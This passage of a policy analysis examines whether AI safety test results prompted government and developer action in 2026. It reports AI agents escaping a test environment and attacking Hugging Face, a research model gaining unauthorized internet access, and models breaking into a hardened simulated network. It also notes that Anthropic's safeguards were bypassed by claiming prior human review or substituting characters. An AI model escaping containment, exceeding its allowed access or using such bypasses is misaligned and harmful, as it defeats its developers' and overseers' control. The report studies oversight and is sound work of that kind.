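Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million a year. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match this as a share of total government spending.

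UK AISI has also had more visible results, including the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credit to it. A larger budget pays for more testers, who find more, so the money may well explain the findings. The size of the budget at a single point in time can't show whether Britain funds the institute because of what it finds. Evidence of that would be a British budget decision that followed a particular result and cited it.

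### Incidents in the summer and OpenAI's pause

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a safety evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. The incident got far more attention than most evaluation results do. In September, after a series of alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, the President asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News notes that the administration had not said how it would check compliance. By November the President had also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI's risks from a council of science advisers.

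Congress did less. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, but they did not succeed.

OpenAI responded more drastically to a separate incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The incident prompted this pause even though no reported metric had crossed a threshold.

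The pause changed how OpenAI used its resources for 11 days. How much the company gave up depends largely on whether it could use the same chips for other work, such as training smaller models or serving customers. The lasting changes may matter more. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test their own containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also begun to require written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

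Some of this may already have been under way. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was also under political pressure that September and had an interest in appearing careful. These reasons could explain some of the permanent changes and how openly the company described them. They explain the pause less convincingly, because it stopped the company's most valuable work and ended once the models could train without internet access. However, this account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose.

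### The December test of OpenAI's models

On December 1, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about two OpenAI models it had tested on its hardest simulated company network. Both broke in without help on every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, so the models did original security research to find one. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Until Mythos did so in April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

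The conditions favored the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute intended. Still, the setup mistake alone can't easily explain a rise from no successes to success on every completed run.

Four days is too short for a budget or a law to change, so the lack of a visible response by December 5 doesn't count as neglect. The test also came too late to affect the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by November 17, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it, unless the institute shared its findings with OpenAI before then. According to UK AISI, the result supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given both models for cyberattacks.

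Anyone who later looks for the effects of this test will have to check which budget plans came before its result. If Congress soon gives CAISI $27 million, people may credit the December result, but the President had already requested that amount in April. An appropriation of $80 million would be harder to explain by earlier plans, and an explanatory statement that cited the test would be even better evidence of its effect.

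### Routine reports and alarming findings

The executive branch and OpenAI responded quickly to the alarming cases. Mythos led to emergency meetings within days, and OpenAI halted its most important training because of a model's unexpected internet access. Of the four episodes in which a result or event clearly or very likely prompted the response, only one began with ordinary testing. In that episode, CAISI found that people could bypass Anthropic's safeguards by claiming a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters, and Anthropic patched the weaknesses.

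That case deserves more attention than it gets. The finding was specific, and Anthropic, which received it, could fix the problem, presumably cheaply. The Brazilian mayors who adopted reminder letters were in a similar position, and neither they nor Anthropic needed legislative approval.

The four responses were meetings, a voluntary pact, a pause and some repairs, and none gave an overseer more money. The President's one request for a large increase in CAISI's funding came before Mythos. Congress had not provided the money by early November, seven months after the request and several months after the first alarm.

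Most routine results had no visible consequence. SecureWorld counts more than 40 CAISI assessments but describes a consequence for only a few weaknesses in one company's models. This does not show that overseers neglected the rest, since a test that finds no new danger should usually change nothing. Alarming findings also shift a sensible reader's beliefs further, so even an overseer who weighed every result carefully would respond mostly to those.

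The best evidence of neglect comes from the period before Mythos. IFP says the government had more than a year's warning that models were approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks, and was still largely unprepared. If that is right, officials could have learned from a series of routine results that trouble was coming, but waited for an alarming one. The AI Action Plan and the $27 million request show that they did some planning. With more preparation, though, the bank executives would have had a planned meeting instead of an impromptu one, and the agency defending critical infrastructure would have had access to the model from the start.

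Bullock expects this pattern to continue, with long lulls and then a burst of activity after "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked." This resembles fire-alarm oversight, except that legislators who wait for alarms usually hear from people who have already been harmed, while Mythos alarmed officials because of what it might do. Officials may have responded partly because the likely victims included banks, which are organized and talk regularly with the Treasury.

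### How far to trust the record

The episodes in the table are not a fair sample. They probably overstate how often results lead to action, because a test that changed nothing rarely makes the news. They could also understate it, because developers and officials may act on results without telling anyone.

A hypothetical example shows how far off the public record could be. Suppose CAISI runs 50 tests, and five produce alarming results. Officials or developers act on three of the alarming results and five of the routine ones. Reporters learn about four of the alarming results, including the three that led to action, and none of the routine ones.

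| | Tests | Led to action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Tests in the news | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Someone who relied on the news would greatly overestimate how often a result leads to action. They would also miss five of the eight actions and wrongly conclude that routine tests never matter.

The cases are not independent either. Four of the eight involve Mythos, and all eight except the repairs to Anthropic's safeguards date from 2026, when the US administration was quarreling with Mythos's developer. They therefore provide little evidence of how overseers treated results in 2024 and 2025, or how a different government would have treated these results. Some key claims, such as CAISI's lack of influence over the export controls, depend on reporters' accounts of private conversations.

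The American part of the record has been harder to check since June 2026 because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments. CAISI could make the record much more useful, without revealing how any attack works, by listing every test it completes, the date, who received the result, and whether anyone acted on it.
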